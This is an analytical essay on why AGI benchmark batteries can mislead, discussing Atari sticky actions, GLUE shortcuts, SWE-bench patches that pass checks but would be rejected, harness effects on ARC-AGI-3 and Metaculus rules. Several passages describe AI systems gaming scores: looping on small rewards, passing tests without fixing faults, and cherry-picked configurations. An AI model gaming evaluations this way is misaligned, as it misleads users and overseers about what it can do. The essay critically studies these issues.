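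| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

On the ordinary version of *Asterix* or *Space Invaders*, the Brute looks about twice as good as DQN. But a small disturbance to the same game removes nearly all of the Brute's score while hardly affecting DQN, so revealing this weakness didn't require a new game.

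Agent57's developers used an older precaution instead of sticky actions. They began each game with a random number of idle steps, and Machado and colleagues found that methods like the Brute still do well under that precaution. The test therefore could not rule out that Agent57 had memorized its moves, although Agent57 learns from the screen as DQN does, and sticky actions barely lowered DQN's scores.

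Machado and colleagues also thought developers should adjust a system's settings on a few training games and then run it once on the rest, because with only about 60 games, developers can fit a method to the whole collection. Researchers followed this practice inconsistently, and some adjusted the settings for each game. The score can also mislead, because in some games a system can collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a person would regard as the point of the game.

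### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Language researchers went through a similar history faster. In 2018 Alex Wang and colleagues released GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, to reward models that understand language in general over models tuned to one dataset. It has nine tasks. In one, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether a film review is favourable. In three more, it judges whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. The other four test inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and one of these is built from Winograd schemas, the puzzles that also appear in the weak Metaculus definition. The overall score is the average across the tasks.

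Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman estimated the human score by giving crowd workers short instructions and some practice on each task. Models passed that score about a year after GLUE appeared, and the same group had already prepared a harder successor, SuperGLUE. Its eight tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, picking the more likely cause of an event, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. SuperGLUE kept the Winograd schemas from GLUE.

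| Suite | Released | Tasks | Human average | A model above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2018 | 9 | 87.1 | XLNet, 88.4, June 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 8 | 89.8 | DeBERTa, 90.3, January 2021 |

XLNet's average score on GLUE also hid failures. It was higher than the human average, but XLNet was ahead of people on only four of the nine tasks, so it would have failed under a rule that required passing every task. Developers also usually trained a separate copy of the model for each task, much as DeepMind did for each game.

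Microsoft's DeBERTa passed SuperGLUE even though it was a narrow system. It could read text and either assign it a label or pick out an answer. It was not designed to write, so it could not hold even a simple conversation, do a sum or plan a journey.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

GLUE's designers claimed to measure language understanding, not general intelligence, so DeBERTa's inability to plan a journey doesn't count against their claim. Evidence that models did well without understanding the sentences would. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested for this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019).

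In MNLI, the largest inference task in GLUE, a model reads one sentence and decides whether a second follows from it. In the training data, when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually does follow, so a model could do well by counting shared words. That shortcut fails on a pair such as "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where the first sentence contains every word of the second but doesn't imply it.

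McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs of this kind, half with a second sentence that follows from the first and half without, and called the set HANS. The models they tested included BERT, a leading language model from Google that had scored 84% on MNLI. BERT was nearly always right when the second sentence followed, but did far worse than chance when it didn't, because it kept answering that the sentence followed. Adding some HANS-like pairs to the training data improved the results sharply, so the models were able to learn the distinction, but the original data had too few examples that required it.

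McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen then trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. But on one simple type of HANS pair, which swaps the subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. MNLI scores therefore could not distinguish a model that had partly learned the role of word order from one that had learned nothing about it.

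BERT itself had not reached the human average on GLUE, so its poor results on HANS do not directly show what a system that had passed could not do. Lifu Tu and colleagues (2020) tested stronger models, including RoBERTa, a version of which had exceeded the human GLUE score. RoBERTa did considerably better than BERT on HANS, though still clearly worse than on ordinary inference questions. Tu and colleagues attributed the gain to the stronger models' ability to learn from the few training examples in which word overlap is misleading. Passing GLUE therefore did not show the understanding that GLUE was meant to test, but the shortfall shrank as models improved, and they improved partly through competition on tests like GLUE.

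### Freelance projects

Today's leading models have not all taken one agreed battery of tests, but they do well on so many exams and programming tests that people infer general intelligence from the combined results. One way to check this inference is to give the models ordinary paid work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for a client. The projects cover 23 categories, such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed to begin, and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. Only ten are public.

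Trained evaluators compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues abandoned detailed checklists because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of a professional standard. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. In October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, although models already did very well on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

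That figure is out of date. In the Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026) both put Fable 5 at 16.1%. Import AI is written by a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the model. The new models also had a better harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and prompts, so the models themselves may not account for the whole rise. On either figure, the best system still failed at about five projects in six.

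No results on these projects are available for newer models, but some have been tested on a comparable benchmark. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, whose outcomes a checker can verify. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Their average scores were between 72% and 77%, so the models often did most of a task but missed something that mattered. The tasks are public, so developers could prepare models for them, and the gap between Gemini and Astra is only four tasks.

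These failures show that high examination scores are not proof that a system can do most remote work. It is much less clear that they disprove the claim that the system is as general as a person. Mazeika and colleagues point out that their projects represent the skills of a whole economy, not of an individual. An architect who had never edited audio would also fail most of them. A success rate of 16% across 23 trades may be more than most people could manage, but nobody has measured how many of the 240 projects one person could finish.

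Even a system that could do every project in the Remote Labor Index might still be unable to hold the jobs those projects came from. To make grading practical, Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to a client or waiting to see whether something succeeds. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but they note that its tasks are well defined and self-contained.

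### Unpublished research questions

In most freelance work, someone else decides what needs to be done. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether a system can decide this for itself. They used the central questions of two then-unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resembles its training data. The answers were not on the web, so the system could not benefit from contamination.

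For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for running experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one of the model's papers got a 2 and the other a 1, both of which are rejections.

The system handled the engineering well. It searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with almost no human help. Its human collaborators, who study AI professionally, had underestimated its engineering. Before the runs, nine of the 11 who answered that part of a survey expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. They also gave it a median 30% chance of producing a paper worth at least a weak acceptance.

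The system's failures were mostly errors of judgment. Its early ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but it dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona study, it planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Its own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and the system answered fundamental criticisms by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It finished with more than half of its budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

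Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness. This system managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending nearly everything in two days. It found realistic data that the first system had mostly ignored, but it too produced no new contribution. They also cite an experiment in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times, with a notepad for recording lessons, and did not improve. The experiment bears directly on Chollet's question of whether a system can acquire a skill that its developers didn't prepare it for.

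Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and the graders had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in this kind of research. The study also had no human comparison. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and most generally intelligent people would also fail to write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days.

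This case is evidence against inferring from success on well-specified AI engineering benchmarks that a system can do AI research. Those benchmarks reward a system for improving a metric that someone else chose, and the failures here were in skills the benchmarks leave out. The case does not show a system passing a test of ordinary human generality without having that generality.

### Code that passes its tests

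A single test in a battery can have the same kind of gap. SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark that OpenAI retired, counts a repair as a success if it passes hidden automatic checks. Open-source maintainers also want code that others can read, that fits the rest of the project and that doesn't break anything the checks fail to cover.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review nearly 300 repairs by AI systems and decide whether they would accept each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the automatic checks. Some of the rejected repairs had untidy code, but others broke something else or didn't properly fix the fault.

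Maintainers are strict and not entirely consistent, so METR also had them judge human-written repairs that the projects had accepted. They approved only about two thirds of these, and the estimate of one half already allows for that. The AI systems had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human programmer normally would, and they dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

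SWE-bench Verified was not presented as a test of general intelligence. But anyone who used it in a battery, or used the similar programming test in the strong Metaculus definition, would take a pass to mean that the system can program. If half the passing repairs are unusable as they stand, the battery overestimates the system's programming skill even before anyone uses the result to infer its other abilities.

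### Passing a test that a system was not built for

One reply to these cases is that later, much broader systems also do well on the old batteries, so perhaps the tests were measuring something real and the early systems that passed were exceptions.

SuperGLUE is the best example. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 took it without being trained on the tasks, using only 32 worked examples of each in its prompt. It averaged 71.8, a little above a version of BERT that had been trained for the tasks, but it did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. Two years later Google's PaLM passed the human average, although only after training on the tasks. PaLM could also translate, write computer programs and explain jokes.

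Inferring breadth from a SuperGLUE score of about 90 would therefore have been wrong for DeBERTa and largely right for PaLM. The two systems reached nearly the same score in different ways, which the leaderboard did not show.

This matches the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem, in which training narrow systems for the tests removed nearly all of the evidence from a pass. Developers had trained DeBERTa and Agent57 for their batteries. GPT-3 had not been trained for SuperGLUE, so if it had passed, that would have been much stronger evidence.

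The reply therefore works for systems that were not prepared for the battery, but it is harder to apply to current models. Developers train these on many kinds of tasks and rarely publish a full list, and the old language tests have been on the internet for years. The Remote Labor Index partly avoids this problem by keeping 230 of its projects private, so Fable 5's 15.8% is probably better evidence of breadth than a much higher score on a published test. A company could still buy thousands of similar projects from the same freelancers and train on them.

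## What the single-system requirement adds

Agent57 apparently used a separate network for each Atari game, and developers usually used a separate one for each GLUE task. Both Metaculus questions require one system, not a collection of specialists, to pass every component test. This single-system requirement is meant to exclude results like those from Agent57 and GLUE, but how much it adds depends on what counts as one system.

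### Two dates for one list

Without the requirement, the milestone arrives when released systems have passed every test between them. With it, the milestone arrives when one system has passed them all. Let t(s, i) be the date on which system s first passes test i, or infinity if it never does. Then:

collection date = max over tests i of [ min over systems s of t(s, i) ]

single-system date = min over systems s of [ max over tests i of t(s, i) ]

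A single system can't have passed every test before each test has been passed by at least one system, because a system that passes them all also meets the weaker requirement. Both requirements are met on the same date only if one system has passed the whole list by the day the last remaining test is first passed.

The table gives invented dates for four specialists and one general system.

| System | Conversation | Language puzzles | Mathematics | Video game |
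|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | June 2021 | Never | Never | Never |
| Puzzle solver | Never | February 2019 | Never | Never |
| Mathematics program | Never | Never | September 2022 | Never |
| Game player | Never | Never | Never | May 2018 |
| General system | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 | April 2026 |

The specialist systems together cover the list in September 2022, when the mathematics program passes its test. The single-system requirement delays the milestone by three years and seven months, until the general system finishes the list in April 2026. The requirement is meant to cause this delay, because in September 2022 nobody has built a system that can do more than one of the four tasks.

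Suppose a programmer spends a month writing a dispatcher, a short program that sends each input to the right specialist. A game screen goes to the game player, a page of equations to the mathematics program, and so on. The programmer sells the dispatcher and the four specialists as one product. That product passes all four tests in October 2022, which shortens the delay from 43 months to one. Unless the rules exclude dispatchers, the single-system requirement postpones the milestone only by the time it takes to write a dispatcher.

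A varied battery of tests needs a rule against dispatchers (programs that route each test to a specialized system) more than a uniform battery does. Very different tests are hard to pass with one narrow method, which is the main argument for using a battery, but they are also easy to tell apart. Almost any program can tell a *Montezuma's Revenge* screen from a page of the SAT, whereas sorting algebra problems by the method they need takes some knowledge of algebra.

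### What Metaculus means by "unified"

The weak Metaculus question requires a unified system, one that can, for example, "explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or Winograd schema question", or report its progress and identify objects while it plays a game. The question's author says this requirement is meant to rule out a system "cobbled together" from parts that specialize in tasks like the listed ones, in favour of "a single system applicable to many problems". It isn't really meant as an extra test of introspection.

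A judge can easily ask for an explanation, but finding out how developers built a system is harder because companies often keep that secret. Requiring the system to be "applicable to many problems" comes close to assuming what the four tests are meant to establish. To enforce this requirement strictly, judges would have to try the system on many other problems, and their verdict would then rest mainly on those problems. Without enforcing it, they would have only the four passes and some explanations to go on.

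Developers can also satisfy the question without a demonstration, by making a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. In a close case, two of those three people would decide what "unified" means.

### What counts as one system

"One system" could reasonably mean that the system uses the same weights (the values a network learns in training) for every test, that it presents the same interface to the user, that it can report on all its tasks, or that it runs in the same configuration throughout. The choice of reading doesn't matter in simple cases, but many real designs count as one system under some readings and not others.

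The table compares the dispatcher with four other designs. A jointly trained network learns all the tasks with one set of weights. A mixture of experts is a network with many interchangeable blocks and a small gating component that activates a few of them for each piece of input. Developers train the blocks and the gate together, and a block needn't correspond to any recognisable subject. A model router chooses between whole models. A language model with a chess engine sends chess positions to a separate program and returns its moves.

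| Design | Same weights | Same interface | Reports across tasks | Same configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained network | Yes | Yes | Only if it has learned to describe what it does | Yes, without special settings for each test |
| Mixture of experts | Yes, though different blocks are active | Yes | Only if it has learned to describe what it does | Yes, without special settings for each test |
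| Model router | No | Yes | Yes, if the models share a record of the conversation | Yes, if the router and not a person chooses |
| Language model with a chess engine | No, since the engine finds the moves | Yes | Yes, but it may not know why the engine chose a move | Yes, if the engine is available in every test |
| Dispatcher with four specialists | No | Yes | No, unless someone adds a commentator | Yes |

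Requiring the same interface for every test doesn't work as a safeguard, because the dispatcher meets that requirement too. Requiring the same configuration usefully prevents developers from adjusting the system by hand between tests, but it doesn't rule out a dispatcher, which needs no adjustment.

Requiring the same weights is less strict than it looks. It excludes the dispatcher as described, but a programmer could combine the four specialists into one network with a small gating layer that switches on one of them at a time. That network would have a single set of weights and be no more capable than the dispatcher.

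The requirement also excludes systems that most people would regard as one product. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls GPT-5 "a unified system", although it consisted of a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI planned to combine the parts into a single model later. If it did so without changing what the product could do, then under the same-weights reading, the later version would count as one system and the earlier version as several.

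GPT-5's two main models could both hold a conversation and answer questions about mathematics, and the router chose between them partly by difficulty. Neither model specialized in one examination or game, so the router had little in common with a dispatcher that sends algebra to a program that can only do algebra. Each part's abilities seem to matter more than the number of parts for inferring that a system is generally intelligent.

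Judges can check from outside whether a system can report across tasks, and this ability requires some connection between skills. The four specialists would fail, because the game player can't talk and the chatbot can't see the game. But a developer could fix this by giving a language model a log of the game player's moves and asking it to write a commentary. The commentary might sound sensible without describing how the game player chose its moves. A language model or a person explaining a chess engine's move faces the same difficulty.

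### An argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

In January 2026, two Effective Altruism Forum users debated the requirement. Greg Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (2026) used forecasts, including those from the Metaculus questions, to argue for an urgent global pause on AGI development. A commenter, fergusq, replied that the listed tests are poor indicators of AGI. Fergusq considered all of them except the Turing test to be narrow tasks, and argued that passing them does not suggest a system would be good at any other task.

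Colbourn answered that the point of using four disparate tests is that one unified system must pass them all, without being trained specifically for only those tasks. He wrote that such a system "would implicitly be general enough to do many other tasks".

As fergusq pointed out, the Metaculus text doesn't prohibit training for the tests. Someone could take an existing language model such as GPT-5 and train it further on SAT mathematics, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same weights would then handle all the tasks, so the result wouldn't be a set of sub-systems. It could also explain its answers and describe its play. But it might generalize only to tasks that resembled its training, and might get worse at others. The 100-hour cap on *Montezuma's Revenge* wouldn't prevent this, fergusq added, because developers could first train the system on very similar games.

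Colbourn quoted the passage about systems "cobbled together" from sub-systems, and fergusq replied that a network trained on several tasks is not such a system. Colbourn accepted the point and added that nobody seemed to be training a network that way, even though it already looked possible.

The concession was right, since the requirement as written doesn't exclude a single network trained to pass the listed tests. Colbourn's remaining point is about how likely such a network is, and a rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a general system exists by some date, and that any such system would pass every test on the list. Suppose also that if no general system exists, there is a 90% chance that each test is passed by some specialist system. Without a single-system requirement, learning that every test has been passed raises the probability of a general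 system only from 10% to 11%.

A requirement that excludes dispatchers replaces the 90% with the chance that somebody trains one narrow system to pass everything. If that chance is 20%, news of a pass raises the probability of a general system to 36%. If it is 2%, the probability rises to 85%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the requirement can add a great deal of evidence when nobody is training for the list, and much less when somebody might be. fergusq would not have been surprised if a company had built such a system to get media attention for its supposed AGI.

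The GPT-5 example has a weakness, though, because GPT-5 could already do many things that aren't on the list. Further training might leave a fairly broad system with a few extra skills. Calling that system general might be roughly right, but the evidence would come from what people already knew about GPT-5. A network trained from scratch on only the four tasks would be a clearer example of a false pass.

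The disagreement is a problem for anyone who uses the forecast, because Metaculus combines forecasters' answers into one date. If some forecasters assume, as Colbourn first did, that the rules exclude training for the tests, and others read them as fergusq does, that date combines predictions of two different events.

### Six hundred tasks in one network

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind system close to the network fergusq had in mind, but on a much larger scale. Gato used one set of weights for 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, producing words, button presses or joint movements depending on the context.

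DeepMind trained Gato largely by imitation. For the games and robot tasks, the training data consisted mostly of recordings of specialist systems already good at them, and Gato learned to predict what those systems would do next. Developers can use this method to combine specialists into a single network. In the imaginary timeline, a developer could record the four specialists in September 2022 and train one network to copy them, which would satisfy the same-weights reading years before the general system appeared. The copying loses some of the specialists' skill, though. Gato reached at least half the expert score on about 450 of the 604 tasks and fell short of that on the rest.

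DeepMind kept four tasks out of the training data to test whether training on so many others had made new ones easier to learn. The four tasks were balancing a pole on a cart after swinging it upright, assembling objects with a simulated robot arm, collecting apples in a three-dimensional world, and playing the Atari game *Boxing*. Ideally, Gato would have learned each task from a demonstration in its prompt, but useful demonstrations were too long to fit. The researchers instead gave a smaller version of Gato further training on a limited number of demonstrations and compared it with an identical network that had no earlier training.

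Earlier training on all the other data helped most with the pole and the robot arm. For collecting apples, earlier training on other tasks in the same three-dimensional world was enough, and adding the rest of the data made no visible difference. On *Boxing*, earlier training didn't help, and the network without it seemed to do better. The researchers suspected that the game's images were too different from the rest of the data, although that data included dozens of other Atari games.

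Gato met the single-system requirement in its strictest form on far more tasks than any AGI battery contains, but its designers still had to train it further for each new task. Gato is old by the standards of the field, and results from four tasks and a small network can't establish how much skills transfer in general. Having one set of weights *allows* practice on one task to help with another, but whether it does seems to depend on how closely the tasks are related.

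Later work with more closely related tasks found more transfer. *Kinetix* (2024) trained one agent on randomly generated physics puzzles in a two-dimensional world, then trained it further on held-out levels. It generally learned these levels better than agents trained from scratch. Before the further training, it failed two difficult levels involving hopping and walking machines. It then became competent at both, which the agents trained from scratch could not do consistently. On one level with a thruster and large obstacles, the earlier training slowed its learning. All the levels used the same simulated physics, so these results provide little evidence about transfer from physics puzzles to conversation.

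### The software around the model

The same network can score very differently on a test depending on its harness. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. During a game, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces older material in a long conversation with a shorter version. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

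| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels. The harness makes a difference of 45 percentage points at high effort and 36 at maximum effort. Effort hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

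In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described how a harness can cause such a gap, based on the poor results of the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra point the same way. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the fragments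 of text that a model processes.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, which it thinks measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

The ARC Prize testing policy gives some support to both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It aims to give people and machines the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information. The people who tried the games had no scratch pad, whereas the Standard harness lets a model keep written notes. But those people could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which a model cannot do under the Standard harness. In this respect, the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions in which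 people played.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW reports that it and many others compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but by much less than the comparison implied.

Some harnesses have a stronger claim than others to be part of the system. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that developers didn't create for the benchmark and that every customer can use, provided the settings and cost are reported with the results. He concedes that this may leave companies' models on unequal terms.

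To judge whether an addition belongs to an AI system, it is more useful to ask whether it still helps on unfamiliar tasks than whether it sits inside the network. There is good evidence for this. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that its hand-crafted harness was built around and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained its makers' solution to one game, much as a dispatcher that sends each task to a specialist program relies on other people's solutions. Astra's memory settings, by contrast, helped across games that OpenAI hadn't seen.

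The same test helps when a model uses tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. Writing a solver for a game that is new to the model is evidence of its ability, while calling a chess engine that someone else built is little evidence of it. ARC Prize still treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players could not run code.

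The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, keeps scores from specialized harnesses off the official leaderboard but predicts that the most general ideas from them will be built into models. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Outsiders first added this in harnesses around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. A forecaster who excluded harnesses would have had to leave out chain-of-thought at first and count it later.

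A developer could choose a different configuration for each test in a battery. GPT-6 Astra has two harnesses and six levels of effort, so it could take every test in twelve configurations. If the developer published the best result on each test, GPT-6 Astra could appear to pass the whole list even though no single configuration did. The collection date and the single-system date differ for the same reason, except that the passes come from different specialist systems rather than different settings of one system.

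Stanford University AI researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised a related concern after Astra's launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that they attributed OpenAI's changing figures to "benchmaxxing", or repeating evaluations with small changes to prompts, harnesses or computing to find the highest score. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% on the website. Those figures match ARC Prize's results for maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched settings. That would still be choosing the better of two results, although the gain here is too small to matter.

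### Testing the whole system

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that evaluators should test whole systems, including any built-in tools. They note that companies now release models with standing instructions, tools and sometimes the ability to call other AI systems. Outsiders often don't know how these parts work, and it may not be possible to separate them. Even if evaluators could isolate the model, its score would not represent the system people use. The researchers add that the human brain also has systems and modules with different but interconnected functions.

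Burnell and colleagues concede that crediting a model with whatever its harness lets it do is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A system that can search the internet can answer questions about historical events without remembering anything, so a memory test becomes a search test. Burnell and colleagues have no general solution and want evaluators to consider each test separately, but they say that the people who provide the human comparison should at least have the same tools.

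Testing the whole system is right for a company deciding whether to buy it. An employer who needs accounts and translations has no reason to care whether one network or ten produces them. Dhar and colleagues' measure G, the expected performance across the tasks we care about, also does not depend on how a system works inside. A dispatcher with specialists for 95% of those tasks would have a very high G, and rejecting it because it isn't a single network would be a false fail for anyone interested in performance. A dispatcher with specialists for only four tests would be useless for almost everything.

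The comparison with the brain supports accepting some systems with several parts, but not every collection of parts. The modules in a brain work on the same problem together, so a person can look at a map and describe the route aloud. The four specialists in the imaginary example exchange nothing. Suppose a judge showed their dispatcher a screen from the video game and asked how many jumps the player would need to reach a key if each jump covered three steps. The game-playing program could read the screen but couldn't understand the question, and the mathematics program could do the division but couldn't see how far away the key was. A question that needs two of the listed skills at once would therefore show that the programs don't work together, without anyone inspecting the system.

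## How a general system can fail the list

Rules that stop narrow systems from passing a battery of tests can also stop general ones, causing a false fail. If the list is long enough, a general system can fail it through bad luck alone.

### The chance of passing everything

Suppose a general system passes any one test 95% of the time and its failures are independent. It would pass four tests in a row 81% of the time, but ten in a row only 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing all ten, it would need a 99.5% chance on each.

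The system is more likely to pass all ten tests if its failures tend to occur together. It passes all ten 95% of the time if its failures always have the same cause, such as a fault in the equipment that connects it to the tests, but only half the time if no two failures ever coincide.

A developer can usually try again, and with five independent attempts, the same system has about a 99% chance of passing the ten-test battery at least once. But retakes help weak systems too. A system that passes each test 60% of the time has a 0.6% chance of passing all ten in one attempt, but a 45% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred attempts.

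The conjunctive rule is much harsher on people. If half of adults could pass each of ten tests, and the abilities behind the tests were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024, or 0.1%, would pass all ten. People's scores on different mental tests actually correlate at roughly 0.5, which raises the share to about 9% if the scores follow a bell curve.

The 9% can be derived by treating each score as a random number specific to that test minus a random number shared by all ten tests. If all eleven numbers are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the scores correlate at 0.5, as required. Someone is then above the median on every test exactly when the shared number is the smallest of the eleven. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

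| Tests in the battery | System that passes each test 95% of the time | Adults, if abilities are unrelated | Adults, if scores correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 81% | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.0001% | 5% |

These figures make it unclear what "human-level" means. Each pass mark in the ten-test battery is an average score, yet a system that reliably passes all ten tests does something that 91% of adults can't. For half of adults to pass the whole battery, the marks would have to be low enough for about 86% of all adults to pass each test.

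The weak Metaculus definition has this problem even in a single test. Its criteria are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, but about three quarters of students who take the SAT score below the mark the definition requires in mathematics, which Metaculus gives as 600 in 2016. College graduates probably did better than average, but many of them would still fail.

Each of the strong definition's four criteria need only be achievable by some people, so there might be nobody who could meet all four. One person might build the model Ferrari and another might answer the questions on law and physics. Requiring one machine to do everything is reasonable if we want to know when AI could replace many different workers, but a system that fails may still be as general as any individual person.

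### Small print

The weak question originally required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, to stop a system from passing by memorizing answers. But a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen ten or more, and would then fail however good it is at mathematics. A student who had worked through ten practice exams would fail by the same rule.

In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet that every current language model had SAT questions in its training data, and that nobody would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. A new exam, written after the model's training ended, would guard better against memorization, but the question requires an exam from about 2015 to 2020. If Metaculus dropped the limit on training data, the first pass could come much sooner without any improvement in the systems.

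The conversation test poses a different problem, because the contest it refers to no longer exists. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), each of four judges in the finals spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one person, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The contest last used judges in 2018 and ended after 2019. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous". Someone would have to organise a similar contest for a system to pass the weak definition by demonstration.

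Even a perfect imitation of a person would often fail under those rules. If the judges can't tell the program from the person, each has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly, so the program has an 11 in 16 chance, about 69%, of fooling at least two of the four. Metaculus requires a system to pass such a test "reliably", and a 69% pass rate isn't reliable in any ordinary sense of the word.

Turing's own proposal avoids this problem because the machine only has to do as well as a human impersonator. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) explains that Turing first imagined a man trying to pass as a woman, then asked whether judges would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. The paper also cites an earlier study in which judges talked to one partner at a time and identified real people as human in only 66% of games, so those people would have failed a test with a fixed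 pass mark of 70%.

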